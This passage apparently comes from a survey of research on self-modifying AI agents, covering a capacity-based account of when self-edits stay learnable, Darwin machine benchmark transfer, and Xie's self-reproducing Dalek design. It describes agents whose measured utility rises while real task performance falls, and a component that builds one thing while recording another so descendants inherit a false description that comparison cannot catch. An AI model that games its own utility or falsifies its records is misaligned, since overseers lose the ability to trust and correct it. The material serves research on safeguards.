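- the architecture, which directs the flow of information
- the substrate, meaning the computing machinery and memory
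- metacognition, which selects and approves edits.

Utility is separate from all five. The agent calculates it from its present state, limited evidence and its circumstances, and makes an edit if it can prove that utility will rise immediately.

The "utility-learning tension" is the conflict between this test and the conditions for learning. Suppose a learner sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases utility. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels, even random ones, on ten different points. If utility rewards the fit to those ten points, the learner can reach a perfect score, but that score is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh point correctly. Changing only the update rule carries less risk here, since the set of available predictors stays the same.

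The paper measures the capacity of a set of predictors by the largest number of points the set can label in every possible way. It proves that the usual guarantee of learning from enough data, whatever the source, still holds after self-modification if and only if all the predictors the agent could reach under its rule for accepting edits have bounded capacity when taken together. Bounding capacity at each stage isn't enough, because an agent that can move freely between sets of one predictor, which have the least possible capacity, can reach every predictor.

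The proposed safeguard accepts an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. Without such limits, a utility function can stay the same while the agent gets worse at the task the function was meant to measure.

The Darwin machine's results may show the problem on a small scale. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided selection, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, but on the full benchmark it rose only from 14.2 to 30.7, so nearly a third of the gain didn't carry over. Still, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which its search had never used.

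*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, by the same three researchers, lists the five parts differently, replacing architecture and substrate with internal state and the interface that supplies reward or utility. An agent that rewrote only this interface would count as self-modifying under the second list but not the first.

### Keeping the description apart from the builder

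Xie points out that in an ordinary agent, loaders and deployment scripts determine whether code the model writes becomes part of the agent or disappears on restart. The Dalek design makes those decisions part of the machine.

Dalek borrows from John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton of 1948. In that design, a description, G, specifies the machine. A constructor interprets G and builds the machine from it, a copier duplicates G without interpreting it, and a controller orders these steps. Because the copier passes G on separately, G needn't contain a description of itself. Dalek adds a language model that writes new components and a compiler that tests them. It also keeps a permanent log, and Xie identifies an individual by its description and log together.

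G includes the text of the runtime, the interpreter that delivers messages and runs components. An individual can't change its own runtime, but it can give its offspring a new one. In one experiment, Xie installed a controller that altered the runtime text before reproduction so that the new runtime would mark every log entry. The parent's log stayed unmarked, while the logs of its child and grandchild carried the mark.

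In another experiment, Xie removed the controller, and the machine could no longer reproduce. The language model wrote a replacement from a specification, without the old source code. The new controller was built differently but followed the same protocol, and it worked for two further generations. Xie's claim that the machine regained its ability relies on describing the controller at the protocol level, since the source code is different. This was a single run, so it shows that such a repair is possible but not how often it would succeed.

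The description can also be wrong, because a component with the right permissions can build one thing and record another. The offspring will then follow the false record. Comparing the descriptions of parent and offspring would not reveal the error, because both would contain it.

Xie can prove that permitted changes always leave a valid machine of this kind, but we can infer little about a machine's goals from its validity. The tasks, repair targets and standards of success come from outside the machine, though instructions inside G still influence how the machine handles them. When asked to write "hello" to a file, the model first produced a component for that one task and never used it. After Xie revised its instructions, the model built a general file tool and completed the task.

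Xie suggests storing specifications in G as well, so that descendants inherit them and can check new components against them.
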